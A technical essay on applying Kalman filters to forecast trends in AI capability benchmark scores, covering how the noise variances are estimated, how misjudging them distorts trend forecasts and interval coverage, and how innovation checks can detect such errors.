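| Monthly releases | Chance of estimating Q = 0, diffuse start | Chance with a fitted starting level |
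|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 72% |
| 27 | 28% | 56% |
| 36 | 19% | 42% |
| 45 | 13% | 30% |
| 63 | 6% | 15% |
| 89 | 2% | 7% |

They simulated series of 500 observations, so the figures for short series are approximate. Shephard reports an older experiment in which Ansley and Newbold simulated 10,000 series of 50 observations each, with settings equivalent to q = 0.011. About a third of the estimates were practically zero. The table's method still gives about the same proportion with a diffuse start.

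With 25 releases and a diffuse start, the chance of a zero estimate of Q is about 30%. The chance is higher if the analyst estimates the drift from the same scores, because the fitted slope absorbs some of the trend's random movement. A zero estimate is weak evidence that the trend is a straight line, because it is only about twice as likely when Q is really zero as when Q is 0.05. It is better evidence against a large Q, because it would happen only about 3% of the time if Q were 0.5.

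With Q at zero and a known drift, the filter gives every past score equal weight, so after 25 scores the next one moves the estimate by only 4% of the gap between the score and its forecast, instead of 20%. The forecast also leaves out the variance that future shocks should add. The 95% interval for the trend a year ahead shrinks from a factor of 3.4 either way to a factor of 1.3, and the true value will fall outside it far more than 5% of the time.

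Stock and Watson's main example shows the effect on real data. They estimated the trend in US economic growth per person from 1947 to 1995, allowing the growth rate to wander. Growth averaged 2.75% a year in the 1950s and 0.62% in the early 1990s. With a fitted starting level, the estimated variance was zero, so the estimated trend was 1.80% in every year. With a diffuse start, the variance was slightly positive and the trend fell from 1.91% in the 1950s to 1.68% in the early 1990s. A growth rate corresponds to the slope in a series of AI scores, so a zero estimate of Qₛ would likewise make the estimated pace of progress constant, even if recent scores had risen faster or slower than before.

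"Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model" (Stock and Watson, 1998) proposes an estimator of q that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The analyst runs a standard test for a break in the average level, then looks up the amount of wandering for which the observed test result would be the median. Suppose there are scores for 25 releases, the drift is known and already subtracted, and the test statistic is 5.0. The paper's table gives 4.2 for the number of releases times the square root of q, so q is (4.2/25)² = 0.028. One version of this method put US trend growth at 2.25% in the 1950s and 1.36% in the early 1990s.

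The method still gives zeros in about a fifth of series like the running example, and its estimates remain very uncertain. Even with almost 50 years of data, the same version gave a 90% interval of 0 to 0.62 percentage points for the typical quarterly change in trend growth. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) replaces maximum likelihood with a form of least squares and describes the risk of pile-up as negligible. But an estimate above zero can still be far from the true value, and a short series may not contain enough information to get close.

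### Fixing R from measured error

Mohan, Naik and colleagues (2015) complain in *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* that most practitioners "tweaked rather than tuned" their filters, so no procedure had become routine. For AI scores, the most useful step is probably to use evidence from outside the series. METR and Epoch AI publish intervals for their scores, so the analyst already has some information about R and can estimate only Q by maximum likelihood.

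The best test of this idea comes from ecology. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015) simulated 1,400 series of 100 observations each, with seven different amounts of movement in the underlying state. They fitted each series twice, once with all the parameters unknown and once with the measurement error fixed at its true value. In the first case, 29.6% of the series had errors in the estimated state at least 50% larger than with the true parameters. Fixing the measurement error reduced that share to 5.0%.

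Most of those simulations used a state that tends to return to zero, which is harder to separate from noise than a random walk. The random walk gave better results, but some variance estimates were still zero when the standard deviation of the measurement error was ten times that of the monthly shocks. This ratio is 4.5 in the running example. For the state that tends to return to zero, the problem persisted even with 500 observations when the ratio was five or more.

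In many of their simulations, the measurement error variance was the one estimated to be near zero. The filter then follows every observation, including the noise. They first noticed the problem when trying to separate the movement of 15 polar bears from the drift of the sea ice. For three bears, the estimated error in the ice data was close to zero and the estimated distance travelled was rather high. Those bears had been on much the same ice as the others, so the fit was probably wrong.

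In the running example, fixing R at its true value roughly doubles the evidence against a large Q. A typical series of 25 releases is then about six times as probable under Q = 0.05 as under Q = 0.5, compared with three times when R is not fixed.

However, fixing R at the wrong value can distort the estimate of Q. METR's published intervals include the error that all AI models share, which belongs in the bias state rather than in R. As a result, for the 2025 releases the intervals imply about four times the variance that the scores show around a straight line. If an analyst takes R from these intervals, the assumed noise more than explains the variation in the scores, and the estimate of Q will almost certainly be zero.

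Repeated measurements can help to estimate that error. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite earlier work which found that several counts of an animal population per survey can be more useful than a longer series. Flagships released in the same week can be used similarly, because the differences between their scores give an estimate of R that doesn't involve Q. But METR's 2025 scores include only three such pairs, and even ten would leave a standard error of about 45% in that estimate.

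### Priors and averaging

Even when R is fixed, many values of Q fit the scores almost as well as the best one, and choosing only the best hides this uncertainty. A Bayesian analysis instead averages the forecasts from all values of Q. The analyst gives each value a weight before seeing the scores, called the prior, and multiplies it by the value's likelihood to get its weight in the average.

Suppose R is known to be 1 and the analyst gives equal weight to Q = 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5. In a typical series of 25 releases from the running example, the scores are about half as probable under the smallest value as under 0.05, and about a sixth as probable under the largest. The weights become 30%, 60% and 10%. The trend forecasts for a year ahead have these variances:

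| Q | Weight after 25 scores | Forecast variance | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 30% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 6.50 | 0.65 |

The average variance is 1.17, and more than half of it comes from the value of Q with only a 10% weight. The 95% interval runs from the central forecast divided by 4.4 to the central forecast multiplied by 4.4. If Q were known to be 0.05, the factor would be 3.4. Each value of Q also gives a slightly different central forecast, which widens the interval a little more.

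Because the prior matters here, the analyst should base it on something they can judge. Movement over a year is easier to judge than a monthly variance of 0.05. Under the three values of Q, capability typically ends the year off its expected path by a factor of 1.2, 1.7 or 5.5. An analyst who thinks a factor of 5.5 would be extraordinary can give the largest Q much less than a third of the prior weight.

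A vague prior doesn't avoid this decision. Auger-Méthé and colleagues repeated their simulations with very wide priors on both standard deviations. None of the estimates landed on zero and the results looked well behaved, but many estimates were far from the true values. They warn that vague priors can make the problem harder to notice. Rerunning the analysis with a different reasonable prior is a useful check, because a large change in the forecast interval means that the scores did not determine it.

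For a single series of AI scores, an informative prior on Q together with a measured R seems the best choice. It uses the outside evidence without taking an estimate of zero as proof that the true value is zero. But two forecasters with different priors can publish intervals of quite different widths from the same 25 scores, and they can't tell from the scores which is right.

### Autocovariance methods

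Raman Mehra published another approach in 1970, and engineers have extended it many times since. It compares the correlations in the data with those that Q and R would produce, then solves for the two variances. The month-to-month changes give the simplest version. If c₀ is their variance after subtracting the drift and c₁ is the covariance between neighbours, then c₀ should equal Q + 2R and c₁ should equal −R. So

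R = −c₁

Q = c₀ + 2c₁

If the changes have a variance of 2.05 and a lag-one covariance of −1, the estimates are R = 1 and Q = 0.05. This calculation requires no search and doesn't assume normal errors. Moghe, Akella and Zanetti (2021) write in *Riemannian Trust-Region Based Adaptive Kalman Filter with Unknown Noise Covariance Matrices* that such methods attract attention because they need the least prior information, require less computing than the alternatives and produce unbiased estimates.

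The formula for Q is unbiased, but with 25 releases its standard error is about 0.6, twelve times the true value, because it finds a small quantity by subtracting one large, noisy number from another. More elaborate versions waste less information by using more lags, or the innovations from a filter with a rough first guess at the variances. They still suit a sensor that produces thousands of readings an hour better than a benchmark with one new score a month.

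The estimated variance can also be negative, which may make the filter unstable. Moghe and colleagues restrict the search to valid variances and prove that the resulting filter stays stable. Stability matters for an aircraft that has to keep navigating while its software estimates the noise. For a short series of scores, the restriction guarantees a positive Q but adds no evidence about its size.

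### Tuning for forecast error

All these methods aim to find the true variances. *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay, 2021) argues that this is often the wrong goal. The true variances minimise the filter's error only if its equations are right. If the equations are wrong, other values may give better estimates, so the analyst should choose Q and R by minimising the error directly.

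They tested this on simulated radar tracking, where the filter estimates an aircraft's position from noisy readings of its location and speed. In each of five scenarios, they used 1,500 flights for tuning and another 1,000 for testing. One filter took its variances from the actual noise in the tuning flights. The other started with arbitrary variances, and an optimisation program adjusted them step by step to reduce the squared error in position. For the standard version of the filter, the test errors were:

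| Scenario | Estimated noise | Tuned for error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flight, simplified radar | 151.7 | 84.2 | −44% |
| Steady flight near a realistic radar | 25.0 | 24.8 | −1% |
| Steady flight at varied distances | 90.2 | 90.0 | −0.2% |
| With changes of speed | 107.5 | 101.6 | −5% |
| With changes of speed and turns | 125.9 | 118.8 | −6% |

They also tried three other versions of the filter, and tuning gave the lower error in all 20 comparisons. The gain varied enormously and was largest in the simplest scenario. There the radar measures only the speed towards or away from itself, and the filter has to convert this reading using an inexact estimate of position. The conversion adds error that the radar's own noise does not include, and tuning compensated by giving the speed reading much less weight. More accurate noise figures would not have helped, since even filters with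 the exact radar noise did no better than tuned ones and usually did worse.

The same approach reduced errors by 18% for pedestrians in real video and by 15% in a simulation of self-driving cars. The team had also built a neural network that beat the standard filter on radar data, but the advantage disappeared once they tuned the filter as carefully as the network. A follow-up paper, *Optimization or Architecture* (Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor, 2023), found that extra training data can even make the filter with estimated noise less accurate, because it moves the variances closer to their true values and further from the ones that minimize the filter's errors.

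AI forecasters should take the argument seriously, since their trend equations are certainly simplifications. But the tuning data in the radar experiments included the true position of every aircraft, and no equivalent data exist for the true capability of AI models. The nearest substitute is to choose q by how well the filter forecasts later scores.

For forecasts one month ahead, this changes little. Once the gain has settled, f is the same every month and the likelihood is highest where the sum of squared innovations is lowest, so maximum likelihood already chooses the q with the smallest one-month forecast error. The sum of squared innovations can't set the width of the forecast intervals, because doubling both Q and R widens the intervals but leaves every forecast, and therefore the sum, unchanged.

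Tuning q for forecasts a year ahead could give a different value, and perhaps a better one if the trend equation is wrong in ways that only show over longer periods. But a series of 25 monthly scores provides little data for this, because its 13 year-ahead forecasts overlap so much that only two cover separate years.

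## How wrong noise variances distort the trend and the forecast

A short series of scores can't determine Q to within a factor of ten, and R can easily be off by a factor of two, so any real filter uses variances that are somewhat wrong. Wrong variances produce the wrong gain, which makes the estimate less accurate. They also make the filter's reported uncertainty wrong, which usually matters more. In the running example, a tenfold error in Q increases the typical error of a year-ahead forecast by only about 10%, but it can reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about half.

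### Reported error and true error

The variance V that the filter reports is also the variance of its actual errors when Q and R are correct. If they are wrong, we need to distinguish three variances. The best attainable variance is what a filter with the correct Q and R would achieve, which is 0.2 in the running example. The reported variance is what the filter calculates from the analyst's Q and R. The true variance is the average squared gap between the filter's estimates and the actual trend. Nishimura (1970), in *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, drew the same distinction for spacecraft navigation at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers rarely knew how noisy their tracking data were or how much solar pressure and fuel leaks would disturb the craft.

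The true variance is easy to work out for the local level model with drift. Suppose the filter uses a fixed gain K, whether or not it is the best one, and its current error has variance V. Over the next month the trend rises by d plus a random shock, while the filter adds only d, so the variance of the error grows to V + Q. The correction then keeps a fraction 1 − K of that error and adds a fraction K of the new score's noise:

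new V = (1 − K)²(V + Q) + K²R

Q and R are the true variances here. The assumed ones matter only because they determine K. In the steady state the new V equals the old one, and solving for it gives

V = [(1 − K)²Q + K²R] / [K(2 − K)]

With K = 0.2, Q = 0.05 and R = 1, this is 0.072/0.36 = 0.2, as it should be.

Heffes (1966), in *The effect of erroneous models on the Kalman filter response*, derived the general matrix version of this recursion, which also allows for errors in the starting variance. His version also applies when an engineer replaces the optimal gains with a simple approximation, the simplest being a fixed gain.

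The true error variance settles because each month's update multiplies the old error variance by (1 − K)², which is below 1 for any gain K between 0 and 2. More generally, *Analysis of discrete-time Kalman filtering under incorrect noise covariances* (Sangsuk-Iam and Bullock, 1990) showed that, under certain stability conditions, the forecast error reaches a steady state even when the gain is not optimal. A filter with wrong variances therefore usually appears to work. Its errors stay bounded, its estimates follow the scores, and its reported variance settles at a plausible value that may be far from the true one.

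In the formula for V, the Q term is error from trend movements that the filter has not caught up with, and the R term is measurement noise that has entered the estimate. At a gain of K = 0.2, these terms are 0.09 and 0.11. Raising the gain to 0.5 cuts the trend term to 0.02 but raises the noise term to 0.33. Lowering it to 0.068 raises the trend term to 0.33 and cuts the noise term to 0.04.

### Ratio and scale

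The gain depends only on q, so an analyst who makes both Q and R ten times too small still gets a gain of 0.2 and a true variance of 0.2. But the filter computes a variance of 0.02, so its intervals are too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, at every horizon. *Discrete-time Kalman filter under incorrect noise covariances* (Saab, 1995) describes a related special case in which rescaling the covariance matrices can leave the gains unchanged.

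An analyst can therefore have an excellent trend estimate and a useless interval. A badly chosen q can also give a poor trend estimate but an interval that is about right, if the scale happens to compensate.

This table shows the results of tenfold errors in the running example. Coverage is the share of nominal 95% intervals that contain the true trend. The figures apply when the drift is known and the filter has reached steady state.

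| Assumed variances | Gain | True V | Reported V | Coverage today | 12 months ahead | 36 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| R ten times too small | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 54% | 90% | 93% |
| R ten times too large | 0.068 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Q ten times too small | 0.068 | 0.36 | 0.068 | 60% | 53% | 49% |
| Q ten times too large | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
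| Both ten times too small | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 46% | 46% | 46% |

The estimate is not very sensitive to errors in q. A tenfold error in either direction raises its true error variance from 0.2 to about 0.35, and a twofold error raises it only to 0.21. This low sensitivity also helps to explain why scores are of so little use for estimating q. A tenfold error changes the gain from 0.2 to 0.5 or 0.068, which raises the variance of the month-ahead forecast errors from 1.25 to about 1.4, and 25 releases are too few to detect that increase reliably.

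Setting one noise variance wrong affects the reported variance much more than the true variance. In the four rows with one wrong variance, the reported variance ranges from 0.05 to 0.68, although the true variance is nearly the same in all four.

### Which direction is safer

Nishimura proved two results that fit the table. The first is that the true variance can't be smaller than the best attainable one. The second is that the reported variance is an upper bound on the true one if the assumed Q, R and starting variance are all at least as large as the true values, and a lower bound if all three are no larger than the true values. Lyu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Analysis of Distributed Filtering under Mismatched Noise Covariances*, found a similar pattern in networks of sensors that share information. In those networks, however, the true variance can sometimes fall below the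 supposed best, because the standard way of combining the sensors' readings is not itself optimal.

This is an argument for setting both variances high, and Moghe and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally done so. But high variances can make the forecast interval much wider than necessary. With Q ten times too large, the 95% interval for a year ahead runs from the central forecast divided by 32 to the same forecast multiplied by 32, when a factor of 3.4 would have been enough. If the central forecast is 49 hours, the interval runs from an hour and a half to nearly 1,600 hours. It will almost certainly contain the truth, but it is too wide to help with most decisions.

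Nishimura also warned against overly cautious settings. In a spacecraft example using range data, position estimates were poor when the assumed measurement noise was either half or ten times its true value. Optimistic settings were "especially dangerous" because they gave the filter the wrong gain early on, when it had little data with which to recover.

The upper bound also fails when one variance is set too high and the other too low. Suppose an analyst attributes too much of the variation in scores to the trend, with R ten times too small and Q ten times too large. The gain is then 0.85, and the filter reports a variance of 0.09 when the true variance is 0.75. Its interval for today's capability contains the true value only 49% of the time, but its interval for next year is so wide that it almost always does. A forecaster who checked only one of these intervals would therefore misjudge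 the other.

If R is set ten times too large and Q ten times too small, the gain is only 0.022. The reported variance of 0.22 looks right because it is close to the best attainable value, 0.2, but the true variance is 1.1. An analyst who takes R from METR's published intervals and then fits Q to the scores risks making both errors.

### Why errors in Q grow with the horizon

For a forecast h months ahead, the true variance is V + hQ. The filter reports the same expression with its own V and the assumed Q. Coverage depends on the ratio between the two:

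(reported V + h × assumed Q) / (true V + h × true Q)

If only R is wrong, the terms containing h are the same in the numerator and denominator. The wrong R distorts the filter's estimate of the current trend, but the filter still adds the right amount of uncertainty for each future month. As h grows, this added uncertainty makes up most of the total, so the ratio approaches 1. With R ten times too small, coverage rises from 54% today to 93% three years ahead.

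The filter adds Q to the forecast variance every month, so the effect of a wrong Q accumulates over the forecast. If Q is ten times too small, the filter adds 0.06 to the variance over a year when it should add 0.6. As the forecast extends further ahead, the ratio of the filter's variance to the actual error variance falls towards one tenth, and the coverage of the 95% interval falls from 60% today towards 46%.

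The same contrast holds for smaller errors. If the true R is 1 but the filter uses 0.45, a typical value for METR's 2025 scores, coverage a year ahead falls only to 94%. If the filter uses half the true Q, coverage falls to 85%. Unlike R, Q can't be measured from outside the series. A forecaster who needs year-ahead intervals should probably put more effort into finding a defensible range for Q than into refining R.

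Wrong noise variances affect score forecasts a little differently from trend forecasts, because R is added directly to the variance of a score forecast at every horizon. With R ten times too small, the interval for the score a year ahead has 78% coverage, compared with 90% for the trend. With Q ten times too small, the interval for next month's score still has 91% coverage because measurement noise hides most of the error at short range, but the interval for the trend a year ahead misses almost half the time. Good short-term forecasts are therefore weak evidence that long-term intervals are right.

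### When Q is set to zero

Setting Q to zero, by fitting a straight line or accepting a zero estimate, is the extreme case. With a known drift, the estimate after n scores is then the plain average of all of them, each adjusted for the drift since its release. The filter reports a variance of R/n, which shrinks towards zero. The true variance is

R/n + Q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

The second term is the error variance added by treating old scores as current. A shock that came after i of the n scores is missing from those i scores, so a fraction i/n of it is missing from the average. Summing the squares of these fractions and multiplying by Q gives the term. For long series it is close to nQ/3, so it grows without limit.

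After 25 monthly scores, the filter in the running example computes a variance of 0.04, while the true variance is 0.43. Its 95% interval for the trend a year ahead contains the true value only 30% of the time. After 60 scores, the computed variance has fallen to 0.017 even though the true variance has risen to 0.99, and coverage has dropped to 16%.

A series that yields a zero estimate tends to look straighter than average, so its past shocks may have done less harm than these figures imply. But even if the filter's estimate of today's trend were exact, the coming year's shocks would keep coverage below 40% after 25 scores.

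Engineers call this kind of failure divergence. Lyu and colleagues prove that the true error settles at a finite value as long as, among other conditions, the assumed process noise reaches every part of the state that would otherwise persist unchanged. A random-walk level with an assumed Q of zero breaks that condition. Any positive Q satisfies it, but if Q is very small, the true error can still become large before it settles. Sangsuk-Iam and Bullock warn that if a state grows by itself and the process noise can't reach it, errors in the noise covariances may also make the filter diverge.

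### One high score

The 16-hour score from the earlier example shows how a wrong gain distorts a single month's estimate. The score was 1.75 doublings above the forecast of 4.8 hours, and the correct gain of 0.2 put the estimate at 6.1 hours. A gain of 0.5 raises the estimate 0.875 doublings above the forecast, to 8.7 hours, while a gain of 0.068 raises it to only 5.2 hours. With the drift fixed, forecasts for later months differ by the same number of doublings as these estimates. The forecast for a year later is therefore 49 hours with the correct gain, 70 hours with a gain of 0.5 and 41 hours with a gain of 0.068.

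Setting R ten times too small or Q ten times too large gives the same gain, 0.5, and the same estimate, 8.7 hours, but a different 95% interval for the current horizon. The interval runs from 6.4 to 12 hours if R is too small and from 3.3 to 23 hours if Q is too large. The correct filter gives 3.3 to 11 hours.

The difference between 49 and 70 hours is modest for AI forecasting. It stays modest because the drift is fixed, so a lucky score can shift the forecast line but can't change its slope.

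### Noise in an estimated slope

When the filter also estimates the slope, the consequences of a high gain are much worse. A filter that has reached its steady state corrects the level by a fixed fraction α of each forecast miss and the slope by a fixed fraction β. Engineers call this an alpha-beta filter. If the pace changes by a random amount spread evenly over each month, and there are no separate level shocks, the best slope gain for a given level gain is

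β = 2(2 − α) − 4√(1 − α)

When the level gain rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.5, the slope gain rises from 0.022 to 0.172, a factor of almost eight.

Measurement noise enters a forecast through both gains. It disturbs today's level, and it disturbs the slope, which the forecast multiplies by h. The two disturbances are also positively correlated, because one lucky score raises both. For a forecast h months ahead, noise contributes a variance of

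R × [2α² + β(2 − 3α) + 2hβ(2α − β) + 2h²β²] / [α(4 − 2α − β)]

The terms in the square brackets come from the level, the correlation and the slope. This table compares the result for a year-ahead forecast with the noise that a filter with a known drift lets through:

| Level gain | Slope gain | Noise with known drift | Noise with estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05R | 0.16R |
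| 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.11R | 0.64R |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.18R | 1.75R |
| 0.5 | 0.172 | 0.33R | 8.8R |

At a level gain of 0.5, the slope's error contributes 6.0 of the variance of 8.8, and its correlation with the level's error contributes most of the rest. With R = 1, that variance gives a standard deviation of about three doublings, so measurement noise alone would typically put next year's forecasts off by a factor of about eight, not counting any future change in the trend. At a level gain of 0.2, the typical factor is 1.7.

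Before the 16-hour score arrives, the forecast for a year after it is 38 hours. A filter with a level gain of 0.2 and a slope gain of 0.022 raises this to 67 hours. A filter with gains of 0.5 and 0.172 raises its slope from 0.25 to 0.55 doublings a month, a doubling time of 1.8 months, and its forecast to about 850 hours. With the same level gain of 0.5 but a fixed drift, the forecast was 70 hours.

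Drawing a line through the last two scores and extending it is worse still. With scores measured in doublings, the forecast for 12 months ahead is 13 times the latest score minus 12 times the previous one, so its noise variance is (169 + 144)R = 313R. With R = 1, the standard deviation is nearly 18 doublings, or a factor of more than 200,000. People who infer a new pace from two consecutive releases are doing this calculation informally, and their result is almost entirely noise unless R is very small.

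### The cost of reacting slowly

Low gains also cause errors when the pace really changes. Suppose capability has been doubling every seven months and switches to doubling every 3.6 months. A forecaster who keeps the old pace expects 1.7 doublings over the next year, but the trend will rise by 3.3. Even if the forecast starts from the right level, it ends up 1.6 doublings too low, or about a factor of three.

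If the filter keeps the old drift after the trend speeds up, it underestimates each month's growth by 0.135 doublings. With a gain of 0.2, its level estimate falls behind until it settles 0.54 doublings below the trend, and year-ahead forecasts are then 2.2 doublings too low. A gain of 0.5 reduces the lag in the level to 0.13 doublings, but the forecasts are still 1.75 too low. Raising the level gain is therefore a poor remedy for a wrong drift, since most of the forecast error comes from underestimating growth over the coming year.

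Estimating the slope eventually removes this error. The estimated slope takes under three months to reflect half of the change in pace when the level gain is 0.5, and almost nine months when it is 0.2.

Mean squared error puts this benefit and the extra noise on the same scale. *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* splits a filter's mean squared error along a given path into the variance from measurement noise and the squared bias, where the bias is the error that would remain if the measurements were exact. The next table applies this split to year-ahead forecasts made six months after the change of pace. It leaves out future shocks, which would add the same amount to every row.

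| Level gain | Forecast too low by | Mean squared error with R = 1 | Mean squared error with R = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.45 doublings | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 doublings | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 doublings | 8.8 | 0.88 |

With R = 1, a filter with a level gain of 0.5 has the largest error of the three, even though the pace has almost doubled and this filter has nearly finished adjusting to it. Its noise adds more error than the slow filter's bias does. With R = 0.1, the order reverses and the slow filter has the largest error. Gains of 0.2 and 0.5 give equal error when R is about 0.26. A forecaster who suspects a recent change of pace has good reason to use a fast filter if R is below that value, but at higher values the fast filter's forecasts would be mostly noise.

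The comparison deliberately favours fast reaction by assuming that a large change in pace has just happened. When the pace is steady, there is no bias to remove, and the higher gain only raises the noise variance from 0.64R to 8.8R. How often the pace changes therefore matters as much as how large the changes are, and a series of two or three years will contain very few changes.

*Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same dilemma in control engineering. The paper's filter estimates an unknown disturbance, such as an unexpected load on a robot, by treating it as an extra state that changes only through random shocks. The disturbance changes the main state at every step, just as the slope changes the level, so the local linear trend is a simple case of the paper's system.

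They consider a disturbance that usually varies only a little but sometimes jumps to a new value. If the assumed shock variance matches the small variations, the filter has the lowest error between jumps but recovers most slowly after one. A larger assumed variance speeds up recovery but increases the error between jumps. They also prove that, for a single step from a common starting point, the true error grows as the assumed process variance moves further from the correct value in either direction. The steady-state results for the running example follow the same pattern.

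Assuming an infinite variance for the disturbance gives an estimator that is unbiased whatever the disturbance does. Li and colleagues remark that control engineers rarely use this estimator because its output is so noisy, and often prefer a smoother estimate that may be biased. For AI scores, the nearest equivalent to the infinite-variance estimator is a line through the scores of the last two releases.

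The trend model assumes that small, normally distributed shocks change the slope every month. If that were true, there would be one correct Qₛ and no trade-off in choosing the gain. The trade-off appears when the slope stays nearly constant for long periods and then shifts, as it may have done when the first reasoning models came out. Any single Qₛ is then too high for the quiet periods and too low for the shifts, and the theory doesn't determine which gain a forecaster should choose.

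### Error that all the scores share

The results so far assume that the errors in different scores are independent, but METR's scores also share some error. Suppose that half of R in the running example comes from this shared error. Each score then contains a shared error that is the same every month and a separate, independent error, each with a variance of 0.5. The analyst sets R = 1, the correct total, and Q = 0.05.

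The gain is 0.2, as before. Less independent noise now enters the estimate, so the usual formula gives

(0.64 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.5) / 0.36 = 0.14

The shared error carries over fully into the estimate because the weights on past scores add up to 1. The estimate's true error variance is 0.14 + 0.5 = 0.64, but the filter reports 0.2. Its interval for today's capability contains the true value 73% of the time, and its interval for a year ahead does so 88% of the time. As with other errors in R, the effect shrinks at longer horizons, where future shocks make up most of the forecast variance.

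The filter's forecasts of the scores are too cautious, because the shared error cancels out of the difference between the forecast and the actual score. The true variance of a year-ahead score forecast is 0.14 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.24, but the filter reports 0.2 + 0.6 + 1 = 1.8, so its 95% interval covers 98% of scores. Someone who compared the forecasts with METR's published results would find the filter too cautious, even though it is overconfident about actual capability.

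No single value of R lets the filter both follow the scores correctly and give an accurate variance for capability. The right value for following the scores is 0.5, which raises the gain to 0.27. The reported variance is then only 0.135, while the true error in capability hardly changes, so the gap between them widens. Nishimura's advice to set the variances high does not help either, because the total R was already correct and the proof requires measurement errors that are independent over time. A separate bias state, like the one introduced for METR's human times, avoids the problem by keeping the shared error out of R.

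Greenberg and colleagues point out that such dependence is easy to miss. In their simulations, the radar's errors were independent from one reading to the next, but the radar measured distance and angle while the filter used map coordinates. For a low target at the same height as the radar, an error in distance falls mostly in the horizontal plane at every reading until the target moves away. The errors in map coordinates were therefore dependent over time, and the Q and R that minimised the filter's errors no longer equalled the actual noise covariances.

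Errors in the scores affect the slope much less, because only the separate part of the error disturbs it. With a level gain of 0.5, the separate error contributes 0.5 × 8.8 = 4.4 to the variance of a year-ahead forecast, and the shared error adds 0.5, for a total of 4.9. If all of R were independent, the total would be 8.8. Because part of the error is shared, METR's data measure growth better than the width of the intervals suggests. This also strengthens the case for a fairly responsive slope for the 2025 scores, where the separate part is only about 0.1.

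This advantage lasts only while the shared error stays constant. Suppose an analyst continued a series across METR's January 2026 change of task suite, which raised recent scores by 0.30 doublings on average even though no AI model had improved. With a level gain of 0.2, the estimated slope would rise by up to 0.02 doublings a month over about the next six months, adding 0.26 doublings to a year-ahead forecast. With a level gain of 0.5, the slope would rise by up to 0.07 doublings a month within two months, adding 0.8 doublings to the forecast.

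A shared error distorts the forecast more when it grows gradually. If the inflation that METR roughly estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.64 doublings, had built up over a year, the estimated level would be 0.64 doublings too high. The slope, once it had adjusted, would be 0.05 doublings a month too high. The forecast for a year later would then be too high by 1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.4.

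## Checking the filter and repairing it

A filter with the wrong variances still runs normally, and nobody can compare its estimates with true capability. An analyst can instead examine the innovations, which are the gaps between each score and its forecast. If the trend model and its variances are right, the innovations average zero, have variance F and are independent of one another.

### Size and correlation of the innovations

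The usual first check is to divide each squared innovation by F and average the results. The average should be 1. *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) calls a filter "optimistic" if the average is too high and "pessimistic" if it is too low. When the settings are right, the sum of n such ratios follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, which gives limits for the test. For example, a series of 25 releases with a diffuse start has 24 innovations, so with the right settings the average should fall between about 0.5 and 1.6 in 95% of such series.

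The next check is the correlation between neighbouring innovations, which should be 0. If the gain is too high, a lucky score raises the estimate too much, so the next forecast is too high and the next innovation tends to be negative. If the gain is too low, the estimate stays above or below the trend for months, so successive innovations tend to share a sign.

Both quantities follow from the filter's true errors. Let P be the true variance of the forecast error for the trend, which is the true V plus the true Q. The innovations then have a true variance of P + R, and the average of v²/F is P + R divided by the F that the filter reports. A month later, the forecast error still contains a fraction 1 − K of the old one, and the filter has also absorbed a fraction K of the old score's noise. The covariance between neighbouring innovations is therefore

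(1 − K)P − KR

The correct gain makes this zero. If the analyst sets R ten times too small, the gain is 0.5 and P is 0.40, so the covariance is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. The innovations have a variance of 1.40, which gives a correlation of −0.21. The filter expects a variance of only 0.20, so v²/F averages 7. These are the steady-state values for tenfold errors in the running example:

| Assumed variances | Average of v²/F | Correlation of neighbouring innovations |
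|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1.0 | 0 |
| R too small | 7.0 | −0.21 |
| R too large | 0.13 | +0.22 |
| Q too small | 1.3 | +0.22 |
| Q too large | 0.7 | −0.21 |
| Both too small | 10 | 0 |
| Both too large | 0.1 | 0 |

The correlation shows whether the gain is wrong, and the average shows whether the filter's predicted error size is correct. An analyst needs both because setting R too small and setting Q too large produce the same gain and therefore the same correlation.

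With 25 releases, only faults in R are easy to detect. Even a twofold error in R puts the average outside its limits about half the time. A Q ten times too small, the fault that ruins long forecasts, leaves the average well inside those limits. The value of 1.3 also applies only in steady state. A filter with a diffuse start has high gains at first whatever its Q, so over the first 25 releases the average is only about 1.2, and the test rejects the filter in roughly one series in ten. The correlation is little better at detecting this fault. Its standard error with 24 innovations is 0.2, so a true value of 0.22 would take about seven years of monthly releases to reach two standard errors.

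A simulation in Piché's *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency* (2014) shows the same weakness with better data. The filter tracked a moving object for 100 steps, with five independent position measurements at each step, and assumed that both noise variances were 1. The test flagged 5% of the steps when the filter was correctly tuned and 95% when the true measurement variance was ten times larger than assumed. It flagged only 28% when the true process variance was ten times larger than assumed, and 2% when it was ten times smaller.

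### Faults that cancel

Errors in Q and R can also offset each other in the average test statistic. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (Chen, Biggie and colleagues, 2023) simulates a particle moving in two dimensions and gives the filter four wrong noise values. One measurement variance was almost three times too large and another was about 40% too small. Over 100 runs, the average test statistic was the same as for a filter with the true values. Its spread was different, so the paper recommends testing the spread as well.

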